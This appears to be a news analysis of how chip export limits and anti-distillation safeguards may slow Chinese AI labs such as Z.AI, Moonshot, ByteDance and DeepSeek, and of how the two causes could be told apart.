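On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in place of its delayed flagship. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion weights and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. The delay gives Z.AI an obvious reason to praise GLM-5.4, but if independent tests confirm the claim, better design can make up for some of what the company lost, at least for a while.

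Moonshot's case is about chips. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, matching the six-month interval described by The Business Times' sources. At that pace, K4 would be due around January 2027. Moonshot expects the interval to double if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would push K4 to July 2027 at the earliest. That delay is only a forecast, and K4 is not late yet.

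The forecast fits Moonshot's search for Blackwell chips, which had already suggested that copied data cannot replace them. Chinese chips would not replace Nvidia's soon either. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 in dense workloads.

All of this comes from anonymous people whose motives are unknown. Someone close to Moonshot might exaggerate the damage to persuade Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips, or to prepare investors for a delayed model. An American company would like to hear that its safeguards work, and so would the officials who wrote the chip rule.

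A bigger problem is that almost every Chinese lab now faces better safeguards and tighter chip limits at the same time, so researchers could not tell from a general slowdown in 2027 which one was responsible. The gap would also widen if Anthropic and Google sped up, even if no Chinese lab slowed down.

We could learn more by comparing labs that differ in how much they rely on advanced chips and on rivals' data. ByteDance has several overseas teams and reportedly forbids its researchers to distil rivals' models, so if it slows down, losing access to chips is the likelier cause. DeepSeek has been moving to Huawei's chips, but hidden reasoning in rivals' models is a problem for it, according to The Information, as cited by Tom's Hardware. If DeepSeek falls behind while ByteDance keeps up, losing access to data would be the better explanation. Either conclusion would be uncertain, because ByteDance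 may not always follow its rule and moving to new chips slows a lab down by itself. The results will also take time, since models released before the February deadline will mostly have used chips that the labs already had.
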